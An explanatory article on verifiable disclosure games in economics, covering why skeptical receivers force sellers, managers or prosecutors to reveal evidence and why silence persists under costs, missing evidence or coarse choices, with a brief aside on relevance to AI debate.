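# Verifiable Disclosure Games: Why Skeptical Receivers Force Full Disclosure and Naive Ones Do Not

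## Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A verifiable disclosure game is a model of communication in which one party has information that another wants, and cares what the other decides. The informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the other party can check whatever he shows. Economists developed the model around 1980 to study sellers, buyers and takeover bidders, and have since applied it to courtrooms, election campaigns and company accounts. Its central result is that when a buyer treats silence as bad news, every seller does better by showing his evidence, except the one with the worst product, who does equally well either way.

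Suppose an independent laboratory tests a company's new bicycle helmet and certifies a score from 0 to 100. The company may print the score on the box or leave it off, but it cannot print a higher one, because the laboratory would object and a court would punish the fraud. A buyer who knows the company has a score picks up a box without one. The theory is about what she should conclude from the missing score, and what the company will print once it expects her to reason that way.

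### States, messages and equilibrium

The company is the sender, the informed party who chooses which true evidence to show. The buyer is the receiver, who sees what the sender shows and then makes a decision. The state, written θ (theta), is what the sender knows and the receiver wants to know, here the helmet's quality. The receiver's prior is a probability distribution over the possible states that describes her beliefs before she sees the box.

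The usual definition of a verifiable message goes back to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), where it is any set of states that contains the true one. Suppose the helmet scored 62, or θ = 0.62. The company can send the set {0.62}, which is the certificate itself, the interval from 0.6 to 1, meaning "at least 60", or the whole interval from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out and represents saying nothing. It cannot send the interval from 0.7 to 1, because 0.62 lies outside it. The sender must tell the truth but may tell as little of it as he likes. The messages available to him therefore depend on the true state, so a company whose helmet scored 30 cannot say "at least 60".

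The assumption that sellers cannot lie needs some basis in the market being modeled. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers markets where the truth can be established at low cost after the sale. A diamond seller, for example, can promise in writing to take the stone back if an objective party finds it lighter than he stated. If he makes a claim but refuses to guarantee it, buyers suspect him of lying and treat him as if he had said nothing. The model excludes plenty of claims that buyers cannot check. Nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means. The detailed case for his skill might be checkable in principle, but the patient would need something like a medical education to follow it.

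Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied the same restriction to a salesman who has a fixed number of pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. Milgrom acknowledged that this version requires more than checkable facts, because the buyer can also check the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can always tell when the salesman is withholding data. Milgrom suggested relaxing this strong assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but did not develop the idea.

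An equilibrium is a situation in which each side does the best it can given what the other side does. In a disclosure game it has three parts: a rule for which message the sender sends in each state, a rule for what the receiver decides after each message, and a belief for the receiver after each message. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, list the conditions that these must meet:

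- In every state, the sender's message earns him at least as much as any other message that is true in that state.
- After every message, the receiver's decision is the best one for her given what she then believes.
- Her beliefs follow from her prior and the sender's rule by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, wherever that formula applies.
- After any message at all, she puts all her probability on states inside it.

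The fourth condition covers messages that no sender was expected to send. A buyer who sees a certificate she did not expect must still believe it.

Milgrom described an equilibrium, in a weaker sense of the word, in which the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. Neither gains by changing course alone, but the equilibrium is silly because the buyer would ignore even a certificate of excellent quality. Requiring her to act in her own interest after every possible report, including unexpected ones, rules it out. Grossman's analysis relies mainly on the same point, since the seller's behavior depends on what buyers would conclude if he did something else.

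### A model small enough to compute with

Most of the ideas survive in a version with one number on each side. The state θ is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every quality in that range is equally likely. The sender learns θ and sends a message that contains it. The receiver then makes a decision a, also a number, and loses (a − θ)², so she wants her decision to land as close to the truth as possible. Her expected loss splits in two:

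E[(a − θ)²] = Var(θ) + (a − E[θ])²

The variance and the mean are both taken over her beliefs after the message. She controls only the second term, which she makes zero by choosing a = E[θ], so her decision equals her estimate of θ. The sender's payoff is a, so he wants her estimate to be high whatever the true value of θ is.

If the receiver learns nothing, she decides 0.5 and her expected loss is the variance of the prior, 1/12, or about 0.083. If she learns everything, her loss is zero. The sender's average payoff is the same in both cases because the average of θ is 0.5. But disclosure helps a sender whose helmet scored 90 and hurts one whose helmet scored 10.

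The original models are more detailed but rely on the same mechanism, in which a slightly better opinion of the product is worth slightly more to the seller. Milgrom's buyer chooses a quantity, and she buys more when she expects higher quality, which raises the salesman's commission. Grossman's buyers want at most one unit each, and they will pay more when they think better of the product. Without this property, full disclosure can fail. Suppose the buyer could only buy or walk away, and bought whenever her estimate was 0.4 or more. Her estimate before any message is 0.5, so every company could leave its box blank and still make the sale, and none would have a reason to print a score. Titova and Zhang make the general point that when the receiver has a finite list of actions, the sender may not reveal everything in every equilibrium.

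### Reading a blank box

A receiver who reads at face value updates on what the sender shows as if nobody had selected it, and does not update on silence. In the small model, a buyer who reads this way keeps her estimate at 0.5 when she sees a blank box. If she sees "at least 60", she averages the interval from 0.6 to 1 and estimates 0.8. She interprets the words correctly but ignores the fact that the sender chose them.

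A skeptical receiver lowers her estimate because the sender chose not to show something. How far she should lower it depends on which senders withhold. If a buyer thinks that companies with scores below 50 leave the box blank and the others print their scores, her estimate for a blank box should be 0.25, the average for the companies that leave it blank. Milgrom used the term "extreme skepticism" for adopting the least favorable belief that the message allows. An extremely skeptical buyer estimates 0 for a blank box and exactly 0.6 for "at least 60."

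A skeptical buyer, unlike a distrustful one, believes every certificate completely and doubts the sender only about what he left out. She needs no past experience with the company, a point Grossman emphasizes, because she reasons only from the sender's motive and the fact that he could have proved more. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If he labels a box "at least six", they can infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they may conclude that the box is empty, because if it held even three apples, he could have said so.

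The sender's incentives depend on how the buyer reads a blank box. With a face-value buyer, the company with a score of 30 leaves the box blank and gets an estimate of 0.5. With a fully skeptical buyer, it would get 0 for a blank box and 0.3 for the certificate, so it prints the score. Economists use the term "unraveling" for the chain of inferences that pushes a reasoning buyer toward full skepticism and makes withholding unprofitable for every sender but the worst.

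### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

Two better-known models of persuasion each differ from this one in one respect. In cheap talk, messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can check them, so the sender can say anything in any state. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a test, and to reporting its result, before learning the state. Drug approval illustrates the differences. A company gains only if a regulator approves its drug. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, initially believes this drug is good with probability 1/3, and approves it if that probability rises to at least 1/2.

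With cheap talk, the company calls the drug good whether or not it is, so the regulator learns nothing and never approves. With verifiable disclosure, a company that knows its drug is good proves it, so the regulator infers from silence that the drug is bad. She approves 1/3 of the time, and every approved drug is good. With commitment, the company can choose in advance a test that every good drug and half of the bad drugs pass. A drug that passes is good with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. She approves 2/3 of the time, and half of the approved drugs are bad. Commitment therefore gives the regulator more information than cheap talk but less than verifiable disclosure.

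Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put all three models into one framework, which varies whether the rules make information verifiable and whether the sender can commit. They predicted that commitment would have opposite effects depending on whether information is verifiable. Subjects in their experiment followed the main qualitative predictions, though not all of them matched the quantitative ones. In the helmet model, commitment would not benefit the sender on average, because the receiver's estimates average 0.5 whatever test the sender commits to.

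### Where the model came from, and the law behind it

The first of the founding papers, Grossman and Hart's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), studied bidders who are legally required to state why they want a company's shares. Grossman (1981) then generalized the result to product quality. Milgrom (1981) reached it as one of four applications in a paper about what it means for news to be good, and named the whole family of models "persuasion games". The two 1981 papers appeared within months of each other. Each cites an earlier draft of the other and describes its argument as essentially the same.

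Economists had previously been more pessimistic about such markets. If buyers cannot learn quality, good and bad products sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products want to keep buyers uninformed. Grossman asked what happens when a seller can prove his quality but would rather not. He thought the answer was obvious where new sellers can enter freely, because good sellers will set themselves apart. He therefore studied the case most favorable to concealment, in which a single seller offers a new product to buyers who have never dealt with him and never will again. He found that even this seller cannot mislead buyers who reason correctly.

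The policy question was whether to add positive disclosure laws, which compel sellers to volunteer true statements, to laws against fraud, which only forbid false ones. The usual argument for positive disclosure laws was that sellers hide facts that would cost them almost nothing to reveal. Grossman's result undercuts that argument, because a seller who can disclose at no cost already has reason to do so. He also argued that broad disclosure laws can do harm. A buyer of new shares can sue after a loss, claiming that the company left out a material fact, so companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that the useful facts are hard to find. But he urged extreme caution about his conclusion, since the theorem fails once disclosure is costly. He also granted that a positive disclosure law appears to help buyers who don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house.

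The caution was warranted. Nearly thirty years later, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the theory and evidence in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. They set out to address, among other questions, why sellers fail to disclose voluntarily and whether the law should therefore require them to.

Milgrom was thinking of courtrooms as well as shops, and asked how well an adversary system informs the person who decides. In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decisionmaker may not need competing advocates. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, competition is generally not enough, although it can be when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. These results matter to people who design oversight of AI systems because in one of their proposals, AI debate, a human or AI judge decides between two AI systems that may know far more than the judge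 and that choose which evidence the judge will see.

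## How skeptical inference forces full disclosure

Suppose the laboratory gives the helmet one of five equally likely grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The company can print the grade on the box or leave the box blank, and it wants the buyer's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible. At first, the buyer infers nothing from a blank box, so her estimate is the average grade, 3.

Companies with grade 4 or 5 print their grades because doing so beats the buyer's estimate of 3. Companies with grade 3 get 3 either way, so we can assume they leave the box blank. The buyer then knows that blank boxes contain only grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Companies with grade 3 now do better by printing, which lowers the average of the blank boxes to 1.5, so companies with grade 2 print as well.

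| Grades that leave the box blank | Buyer's estimate for a blank box | Grades that now gain by printing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The company with grade 1 gets an estimate of 1 whether it prints or not. If the company with grade 3 had printed at the first opportunity, the chain would have been one round shorter, with the same outcome. The rounds need not take place in the market, since a company that can work through the table in advance will print on the first day.

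From start to finish, the buyer's estimate falls by two points for grade 1 and one point for grade 2, and rises by one point for grade 4 and two points for grade 5. The average estimate across the five companies is 3 in every row. The average stays the same whenever the buyer draws the right conclusion from what she sees, and the general proof uses this fact.

### Why a silent group falls apart

In the earlier model, quality θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sender's payoff is the receiver's estimate. Suppose that in some equilibrium a group of senders stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's estimate after silence is the group's average quality. Unless all its members have the same quality, at least one is above that average. He could show his certificate and get an estimate equal to his true quality, which is higher than the estimate after silence. Silence is therefore not his best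 choice, so this is not an equilibrium.

Senders who all have the same quality could be the only silent ones only if that quality is the lowest. If receivers estimated a silent sender's quality at 0.3, every sender below 0.3 would want to be silent too, and the silent senders would no longer all have the same quality.

Suppose senders disclose if their quality is above a threshold t and stay silent if it is below. The silent senders' average quality is t/2. With a threshold of 0.5, a company that leaves its box blank earns 0.25, so a company with a score of 0.4 gains 0.15 by printing it. For every t above zero, some company just below the threshold gains by disclosing, so the only threshold that can last is t = 0.

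Senders can also be vague without being silent, and the same reasoning applies to any group that sends the same vague message. Milgrom dealt with all messages at once by comparing averages. In the helmet model his proof has three steps:

1. In every state, the estimate that the sender's message earns him is at least θ, because otherwise he would show the certificate and get θ.
2. Averaged over all states, the estimates equal the average of θ, which is 0.5. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any set of messages.
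3. The estimates are never below θ and they have the same average as θ. So they equal θ, except possibly on a set of states with probability zero.

In other words, the buyer can't overestimate some helmets without underestimating others, and any company whose helmet she underestimates can correct her.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data that are informative but not conclusive about quality. Milgrom concludes that the buyer's estimate is the same as if she had seen all of them, and he calls this full disclosure even if the salesman's report is vague. A company with a score of 62 that prints "at least 62" has disclosed fully in this sense if the buyer concludes that the score is 62.

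### Reading silence as the worst case

The proof shows that any equilibrium must reveal the state, but not that one exists. To construct one, let every sender show his certificate and let the receiver estimate 0 if she sees none. A sender of quality θ gets θ by disclosing and 0 by staying silent, so he has no reason to change. The receiver's estimate is correct after every certificate, and her belief that silence means 0 is consistent with the message because silence rules out no state.

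If every sender discloses, the receiver never observes silence, so Bayes' rule doesn't tell her what to think of it. The most pessimistic belief is still the only one that fits with full disclosure in this model, so her pessimism isn't just an assumption made to get the result. If she gave a blank box 0.1, for example, the companies with scores below 10 would all leave their boxes blank, the average score in those boxes would be 5, and her belief would be wrong. *Random Disclosure Costs*, a paper on markets where disclosing costs money, notes that if a full-disclosure equilibrium exists in such a market, the most pessimistic reading of silence can support it there too.

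A skeptical receiver also reads a vague statement as the worst state it allows, so she takes "2 or 4" to mean 2. Vagueness therefore can't help the sender. Any true statement allows the true state θ, so the worst state it allows is θ or lower. The highest estimate he can get is θ, and he gets it by certifying θ exactly or by saying "at least θ". Either way, the receiver learns the truth and her expected loss is zero.

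This is why a single sender can be enough for Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated and well-informed receiver, who knows, among other things, what the sender wants. They set out to examine the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If one biased sender already leaves the receiver with zero loss, a second sender adds nothing.

The skeptical rule contains no probabilities, so a buyer who thinks good helmets are rare and one who thinks they are common reach the same estimate. But to apply the rule, she must know what there is to ask about. A buyer who has never heard that sunlight weakens some plastics will not notice that the box lists no sunlight test. She must also know which way the sender leans, because otherwise she can't tell which state is the "worst". If a shop assistant might be earning commission from either of two manufacturers,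 his silence about one helmet's score could hide a bad result or a good one.

Even a perfectly skeptical receiver can learn only what the sender knows. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studied a sender who initially knows no more than the receiver about whether a state is high or low, and who can investigate secretly and at no cost before he reports. Suppose he can prove news better than the receiver's prior, so that at least one message, even on the most skeptical reading, leaves him strictly better off than if the receiver had learned nothing. Then in every equilibrium the receiver reads his messages in the least favorable way and learns exactly what he found out. This holds even when his claims are only partly verifiable, a case in which unraveling typically fails if the sender does not choose what information he gets.

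The sender still has influence, because he chooses what to find out. The drug company in the earlier example could commit to a test that every good drug and half of the bad ones pass. In Escudé's model, a company that can fully prove its findings does just as well without commitment, by running that test in secret and showing the result. The regulator then knows everything the company knows, but neither knows which of the drugs that passed are bad, because the company deliberately chose a test that doesn't reveal this.

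### What the proof assumes

Each step of the argument uses an assumption about the sender or the receiver, and several of them are easy to overlook:

- The sender has the evidence, and the receiver knows that he has it. The proof relies on the above-average member of a silent group holding a certificate. If some senders have none, silence may be innocent.
- He can prove the state at no cost. A small cost does not always matter. If printing cost half a grade in the five-grade example, a company with grade 2 would net 1.5 from printing against 1 from a blank box, and would still print. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) contains a general version of this point: a cost prevents unraveling only when it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing.
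- He prefers a higher decision in every state. A sender who sometimes wanted a lower one might be content for the receiver to underestimate him.
- The receiver draws the inference. The proof sets her estimate after silence equal to the average of the senders who actually stay silent. A naive receiver does not adjust it.
- Her decision rises with every small improvement in her estimate.
- All of this is common knowledge, which means that each side knows it, knows that the other side knows it, and so on without end.

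Economists often leave the point about small improvements off the list. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) shows what happens without it. In its example, a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She buys the product alone if her estimate of quality is at least 1/2 but below 3/4, and the bundle if it is at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and, in the simplest version, nothing from the product alone.

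If every seller proved his quality, only the quarter of sellers at 3/4 or above would sell the bundle. But in another equilibrium, every seller with a quality of 1/2 or more says only that it is at least 1/2. Their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle, and half of all sellers make the sale. She underestimates a seller whose quality is 0.9, but he has no reason to correct her, because she is already buying everything he has to sell. Milgrom's averaging argument fails at its first step, which depends on a sender whom the buyer underestimates gaining by showing his certificate.

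The certificate still limits how much sellers can hide. Suppose the product alone earns the seller 0.6. If he could commit in advance, he would pool qualities from about 0.17 to 0.83 and recommend that the buyer take the product alone. Without commitment this policy fails, because a seller with a quality between 0.75 and 0.83 can prove his quality and sell the bundle instead. In the seller's best equilibrium, the pool therefore ends at 0.75, and he earns less than with commitment. Full disclosure remains an equilibrium in all versions of the example, and it is the best one for the buyer. Shishkin and colleagues found that the same market can support full disclosure, the seller's best equilibrium, and every level of seller profit in between. The theory does not settle which of these to expect.

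### Counting the steps of reasoning

Common knowledge is a demanding assumption, and one may wonder how much of it the result really uses. In the five-grade example the answer depends on where the reasoning begins. If it begins with a buyer who reads a blank box at face value, there are six steps:

1. Companies with grades 4 and 5 expect a blank box to earn 3, so they print.
2. The buyer expects this and lowers her estimate to 2.
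3. The company with grade 3 expects that, and prints.
4. The buyer lowers her estimate to 1.5.
5. The company with grade 2 prints.
6. The buyer concludes that a blank box means grade 1.

The last step requires six nested beliefs, alternating between the buyer and the company. The outermost is the buyer's belief about what the company thinks, and the innermost is the company's belief that she reads blank boxes at face value.

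Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, counted the steps without fixing a starting belief about silence. They eliminated strategies level by level. At each level, a player keeps only the strategies that are best under some cautious belief, one that gives positive probability to everything the other player might still do. At level 1, the buyer reads an exact certificate correctly. At level 2, the seller with the best grade shows it, because any vaguer message risks a lower estimate. At level 3, the buyer no longer thinks a vague message could come from the best seller, and the same reasoning then applies to the next grade down.

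With two possible qualities, the seller needs two levels and the buyer three. With four, the seller needs six and the buyer seven. Each extra quality adds two levels for each of them, so with five grades the seller would need eight and the buyer nine. The count is three higher than in the face-value version because reading a certificate correctly now takes its own level, and because companies with grades 4 and 5 no longer start disclosing at the same level. The company with grade 4 can't count on a blank box earning only 3.

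Vaguer messages take more work to interpret. In the four-quality game, a buyer needs three levels of reasoning to infer the lowest quality a message allows if it allows two qualities, five if it allows three, and seven if it allows all four. Silence allows all four, so it is the hardest message to interpret correctly.

The procedure also relies heavily on caution. If the company with grade 5 were certain that the buyer would take a blank box for a 5, it would have no reason to print anything. It prints its grade because it gives some weight to the possibility that the buyer would assume a lower one. Li and Schipper point out that solution concepts without any notion of caution or skepticism, such as plain Bayesian Nash equilibrium, do not uniquely predict unraveling. Their buyer's skepticism follows from the procedure rather than from a separate assumption.

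With a continuous range of qualities, the chain never finishes. In the uniform model, starting from a face-value estimate of 0.5, each round halves the threshold, so companies below (1/2)^k are still silent after k rounds. But the remaining loss shrinks quickly. When companies below t stay silent and the receiver knows it, her expected loss is t³/12, which is 0.083 with no disclosure, 0.010 after one round and 0.001 after two. So the receiver learns nearly everything within a couple of rounds, as long as the sender has reasoned equally far.

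Extreme skepticism, however, is the right response to silence only when the senders expect it. Suppose the companies stop after one round, so that everyone below 0.5 stays silent, but the buyer reads a blank box as 0. Her expected loss is then 0.042, four times what it would be if she used the correct estimate of 0.25, and exactly what it would be if she read the blank box at face value, as 0.5.

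### Why some receivers are more skeptical than others

So far the receiver has been certain that the sender holds a certificate. In a trial, a juror usually can't be sure what evidence the prosecutor has, and two jurors may disagree about it. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, asked which beliefs make a receiver more skeptical. In his model, a sender can leave out evidence to pass for a sender who holds less. A prosecutor with DNA evidence can act like one who has none, but the reverse is impossible.

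Call the two receivers' priors f and g. Receiver f expects more evidence than receiver g if, whenever a sender of type t can pass for type t′ by omission,

f(t) / f(t′) ≥ g(t) / g(t′)

where both ratios are defined. Put simply, f thinks the better-equipped sender relatively more likely. Rappoport proved that the receiver who expects more evidence then makes a decision that is no better for the sender, whatever evidence he actually has and whatever the receiver's own preferences are. For two priors that consider the same types possible, the converse holds too. If one receiver is harder on the sender under all possible preferences, she must expect more evidence in this sense.

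A prosecutor may or may not have found a witness. A juror's estimate of guilt would be 0.9 with a witness who saw the defendant, 0.1 with a witness who was there and did not see him, and 0.5 with no witness. The prosecutor presents the helpful witness and hides the harmful one, so a juror who sees no witness doesn't know whether one was hidden. Suppose she thinks there was no witness with probability 1/2, and a helpful or a harmful one with probability 1/4 each. Her estimate is then (1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.1) / (3/4), or about 0.37. Another juror thinks witnesses are easier to find and puts these probabilities at 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. She estimates about 0.23 in the same trial. A juror who is certain that the prosecutor found a witness estimates 0.1, which is the unraveling result.

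These jurors differ only in how much they think there is to hide. They are equally suspicious by temperament, and they agree that a witness, once found, is as likely to help as to harm. Rappoport connects his theorem to the "CSI effect", citing a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. The theorem offers one explanation for that pattern, but the finding is weak support for the theorem because jurors who know more about forensics may differ from others in many ways.

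The theorem looks almost obvious in the witness example, because the prosecutors who hide something are the ones with bad evidence. It is less obvious when there are several pieces of evidence. Rappoport adds a second witness to a crime that took place sometime between 8 and 11 in the morning. The first witness was there around 8 and the second around 11. One identification helps the prosecutor, but if both witnesses claim to have seen the crime, they contradict each other and the case collapses. In the equilibrium he describes, a prosecutor with one identification does no better than a prosecutor with no witness, and a prosecutor with two contradictory identifications gets the same result by staying silent. A juror who expects more evidence thinks it more likely that a silent prosecutor has one good witness, which raises her estimate, and more likely that he has two contradictory ones, which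 lowers it. Rappoport proves that her estimate can't rise on balance.

A receiver who expects more pieces of evidence on average is not necessarily more skeptical. The ratio condition has to hold for every pair of types it covers, and if it fails, there are preferences for which some sender does better with the receiver who expects more. The theorem also confirms a common intuition about reputation, that a strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks he is more likely to be someone who always reveals everything.

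The model generally has many equilibria, and Rappoport compares receivers in the one that is best for the receiver. He relies partly on Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), who showed that if senders have a small probability of being honest, the equilibrium outcome is unique and converges to the receiver-best one as that probability shrinks to zero. The comparison holds the sender's actual evidence fixed and changes only what the receiver believes about it. This is the situation of a prosecutor who questions potential jurors before a trial and wants to seat those who think he has little evidence.

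## Why a rational receiver may still meet silence

The jurors in Rappoport's model reason correctly, yet a prosecutor can still gain by hiding a harmful witness from them. Withholding therefore doesn't prove that receivers are naive. The simplest alternative explanation is innocent silence, where a sender has no evidence or finds it too costly to show.

### Senders who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, such as an earnings forecast. One answer is that a manager sometimes has no forecast and cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager knows nothing or knows something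 bad, so some managers with bad news stay silent.

In the helmet market, suppose the laboratory has tested only some of the helmets. A company has a score with probability p, whatever the quality of its helmet. Buyers know p, but they can't tell which companies have scores. If tested companies print scores above a threshold t, blank boxes come from two groups. Untested companies make up 1 − p of the market, with an average quality of 1/2. Tested companies below t make up pt of the market, with an average of t/2. The buyer's estimate for a blank box is therefore

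[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company with a score of exactly t must do equally well by printing and by leaving the box blank, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The share of blank boxes, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that a company has a score (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of boxes left blank | Share of blank boxes that hide a score |
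|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

When a few companies have no score to disclose, many others can hide theirs. Even if only one company in a hundred has no score, one in ten leaves the box blank, and nine out of ten of those are hiding a score. The chain of inferences starts as it did in the five-grade example, but the untested companies can't leave the silent group, and they keep its average quality from falling to zero.

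With p = 0.75, the buyer correctly estimates that helmets in blank boxes average 1/3. The untested companies lose out, because their helmets average 1/2 but sell as if they averaged 1/3. The buyer is also less well informed than she would be if every tested company printed its score. Her expected loss is 0.037 instead of 0.021, but no other estimate for blank boxes would reduce it.

*Random Disclosure Costs* gives a short argument that this model has only one equilibrium. If there were two, every sender would do at least as well in the one with the higher estimate after silence, and some would do strictly better. Correct estimates must average to the prior mean in both, so the two can't differ. A market where some companies are silent because they have no score therefore has no other equilibrium in which every company with a score discloses it. The result depends on companies being unable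 to prove that they have no score. If the laboratory published a list of the helmets it had tested, buyers would know which blank boxes held untested helmets, and the tested companies would have to print their scores.

The probability p may itself depend on how buyers read silence. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender pays to learn about the state and then decides whether to have his findings certified. If certification is free, he learns nothing in equilibrium and so has nothing to hide. He would never pay for a finding worth exactly what silence earns him, so any finding he withheld would be worse than the receiver assumed, and her assumption could never be right.

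### When disclosure costs money

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) explained silence by a fixed cost of disclosing, such as an auditor's fee or the harm from giving competitors useful information. Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and printing a score on the box costs c. Companies scoring below some threshold t leave the box blank, so buyers value a blank box at the average score of those companies, t/2. A company at the threshold gets the same from printing, t − c, as from a blank box, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.25, half the companies stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more nobody prints.

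Some helmets here are worth almost nothing, unlike in the five-grade example, so any positive cost produces some silence. This isn't true of every market with very bad products. *Random Disclosure Costs* has an example in which quality has no lower limit and extremely bad products are fairly common. Companies below any threshold are on average at least 1 unit worse than the threshold, so if disclosure costs less than 1, a company at the threshold would pay to separate itself from them, and no silent group can last. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines a cost with innocent silence, meaning a chance that the sender has nothing to disclose, and finds that a threshold then exists at every cost, including zero. If the threshold were very low, most of the silent senders would be ones who had nothing to show, and the receiver wouldn't think badly of them.

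*Random Disclosure Costs* treats both explanations as special cases of one model, in which each sender has a disclosure cost that the receiver can't see. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if the cost is the same for everyone, and to Dye's if it is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest. A sender discloses when his quality minus his cost is at least the estimate the receiver would make if he stayed silent. Combining the two frictions leads to more silence, and in the helmet market with p = 0.75, adding a printing cost of 0.1 raises the disclosure threshold from 0.33 to 0.44.

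Costs that vary across senders also help explain why firms often forecast earnings below what analysts expect. In simpler models, where every sender faces the same cost or disclosure is free for everyone with evidence, nobody discloses news below a certain level. *Random Disclosure Costs* fits the general model to 19,060 annual observations of whether firms issued an earnings forecast. Its estimates imply that firms whose earnings later came in one standard deviation below analysts' expectations had issued a forecast about 30% of the time, against 38% for firms that beat expectations by as much. The estimated cost averages 1.8 standard deviations but varies so widely that about a third of firms would have a negative one, meaning that they gain from disclosing for reasons other than the news itself.

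These estimates can't show that investors read silence correctly, because the method assumes that they do. The data on who discloses determine only the sum of the average cost and investors' estimate after silence, and the paper calculates that estimate by assuming investors are right on average. The assumption makes little difference in this market, because the correct estimate for a silent firm is only 0.11 standard deviations below expectations. An investor who didn't lower their estimate after silence would be nearly right.

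### Evidence that proves only part of the truth

So far the sender has had either complete proof or none. In his lecture slides *Module 4*, Xu Jiang works through a 1994 model by Shin in which a manager may have proof of some facts about his firm's value but not others. In the helmet example, suppose each grade has its own test, which a helmet passes if it has that grade or a better one. The company has each test result with some probability, and outsiders don't know which results it has.

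If buyers believed that companies showed every result they had, a company would gain by hiding its failures. In Shin's equilibrium, companies show their passes and hide their failures. A company whose best available result is a pass on the grade 3 test says "at least 3". A buyer who takes this at face value averages grades 3, 4 and 5 and estimates 4, while an extremely skeptical buyer estimates 3. The correct estimate lies between the two, because a company with a grade 5 helmet would say "at least 3" only if it had neither the grade 4 nor the grade 5 result. If a company has each result with probability 1/2, grades 3, 4 and 5 get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the correct estimate is about 3.57. If the probability is 0.9, it is about 3.11.

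Receivers here are skeptical of what the sender shows as well as of silence, and some doubt always remains because a company with a grade 5 helmet may be unable to prove it. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Shaofei Jiang (2019) studied a case in which no amount of evidence can remove the doubt. A new hedge fund trades privately before it opens to investors, and its manager then shows them part of its trading record. He can leave out the early weeks but can't pick individual weeks to show. Investors don't know when trading began, so however long a record he shows, he may have left out an earlier run of bad weeks.

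In the equilibrium that Shaofei Jiang describes, some managers include early bad weeks that they could have cut, and investors think no worse of them for it. This happens because if every manager with a mostly poor record showed nothing, investors would think very badly of an empty record. A manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good ones would then do better to show his. If two cuts of the record look equally good, the manager shows at least the longer one, because funds with shorter histories can't produce it. So a sender who volunteers some bad news may not have shown everything.

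### Receivers with few choices

Silence can also last when every sender can prove their quality for free. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a buyer can take nothing, a product or a bundle. Sellers who send the same vague message need not have similar qualities. Suppose the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 and those above 11/16 all say only that their quality is in one of these two ranges. Their average quality is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. Sellers between 5/16 and 11/16 sell only the product, so a seller with a quality of 0.3 earns more than one with 0.6.

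The seller with quality 0.6 can't copy the message because it would be false for him, and proving his quality wouldn't help because 0.6 is too low to sell the bundle. Sellers earn 50% more than under full disclosure. The buyer knows all of this and still has no better response to the message.

In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), neither state is better for the sender to reveal. The sender is an incumbent politician who knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would suit the country, and the voter thinks each equally likely. She gets 1 from the suitable challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If he says nothing, choosing a challenger gives her 0.5 on average, so she keeps him. If he reveals which challenger is suitable, she elects that challenger and he loses his job.

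In other equilibria, the voter takes silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, and the incumbent always loses. Gieczewski and Titova consider these implausible because an incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both states, and if he said so openly, the voter would have no reason to doubt him. Their proposed criterion for choosing between equilibria leaves only the one in which he says nothing and the voter, despite reasoning correctly, gives up 0.1.

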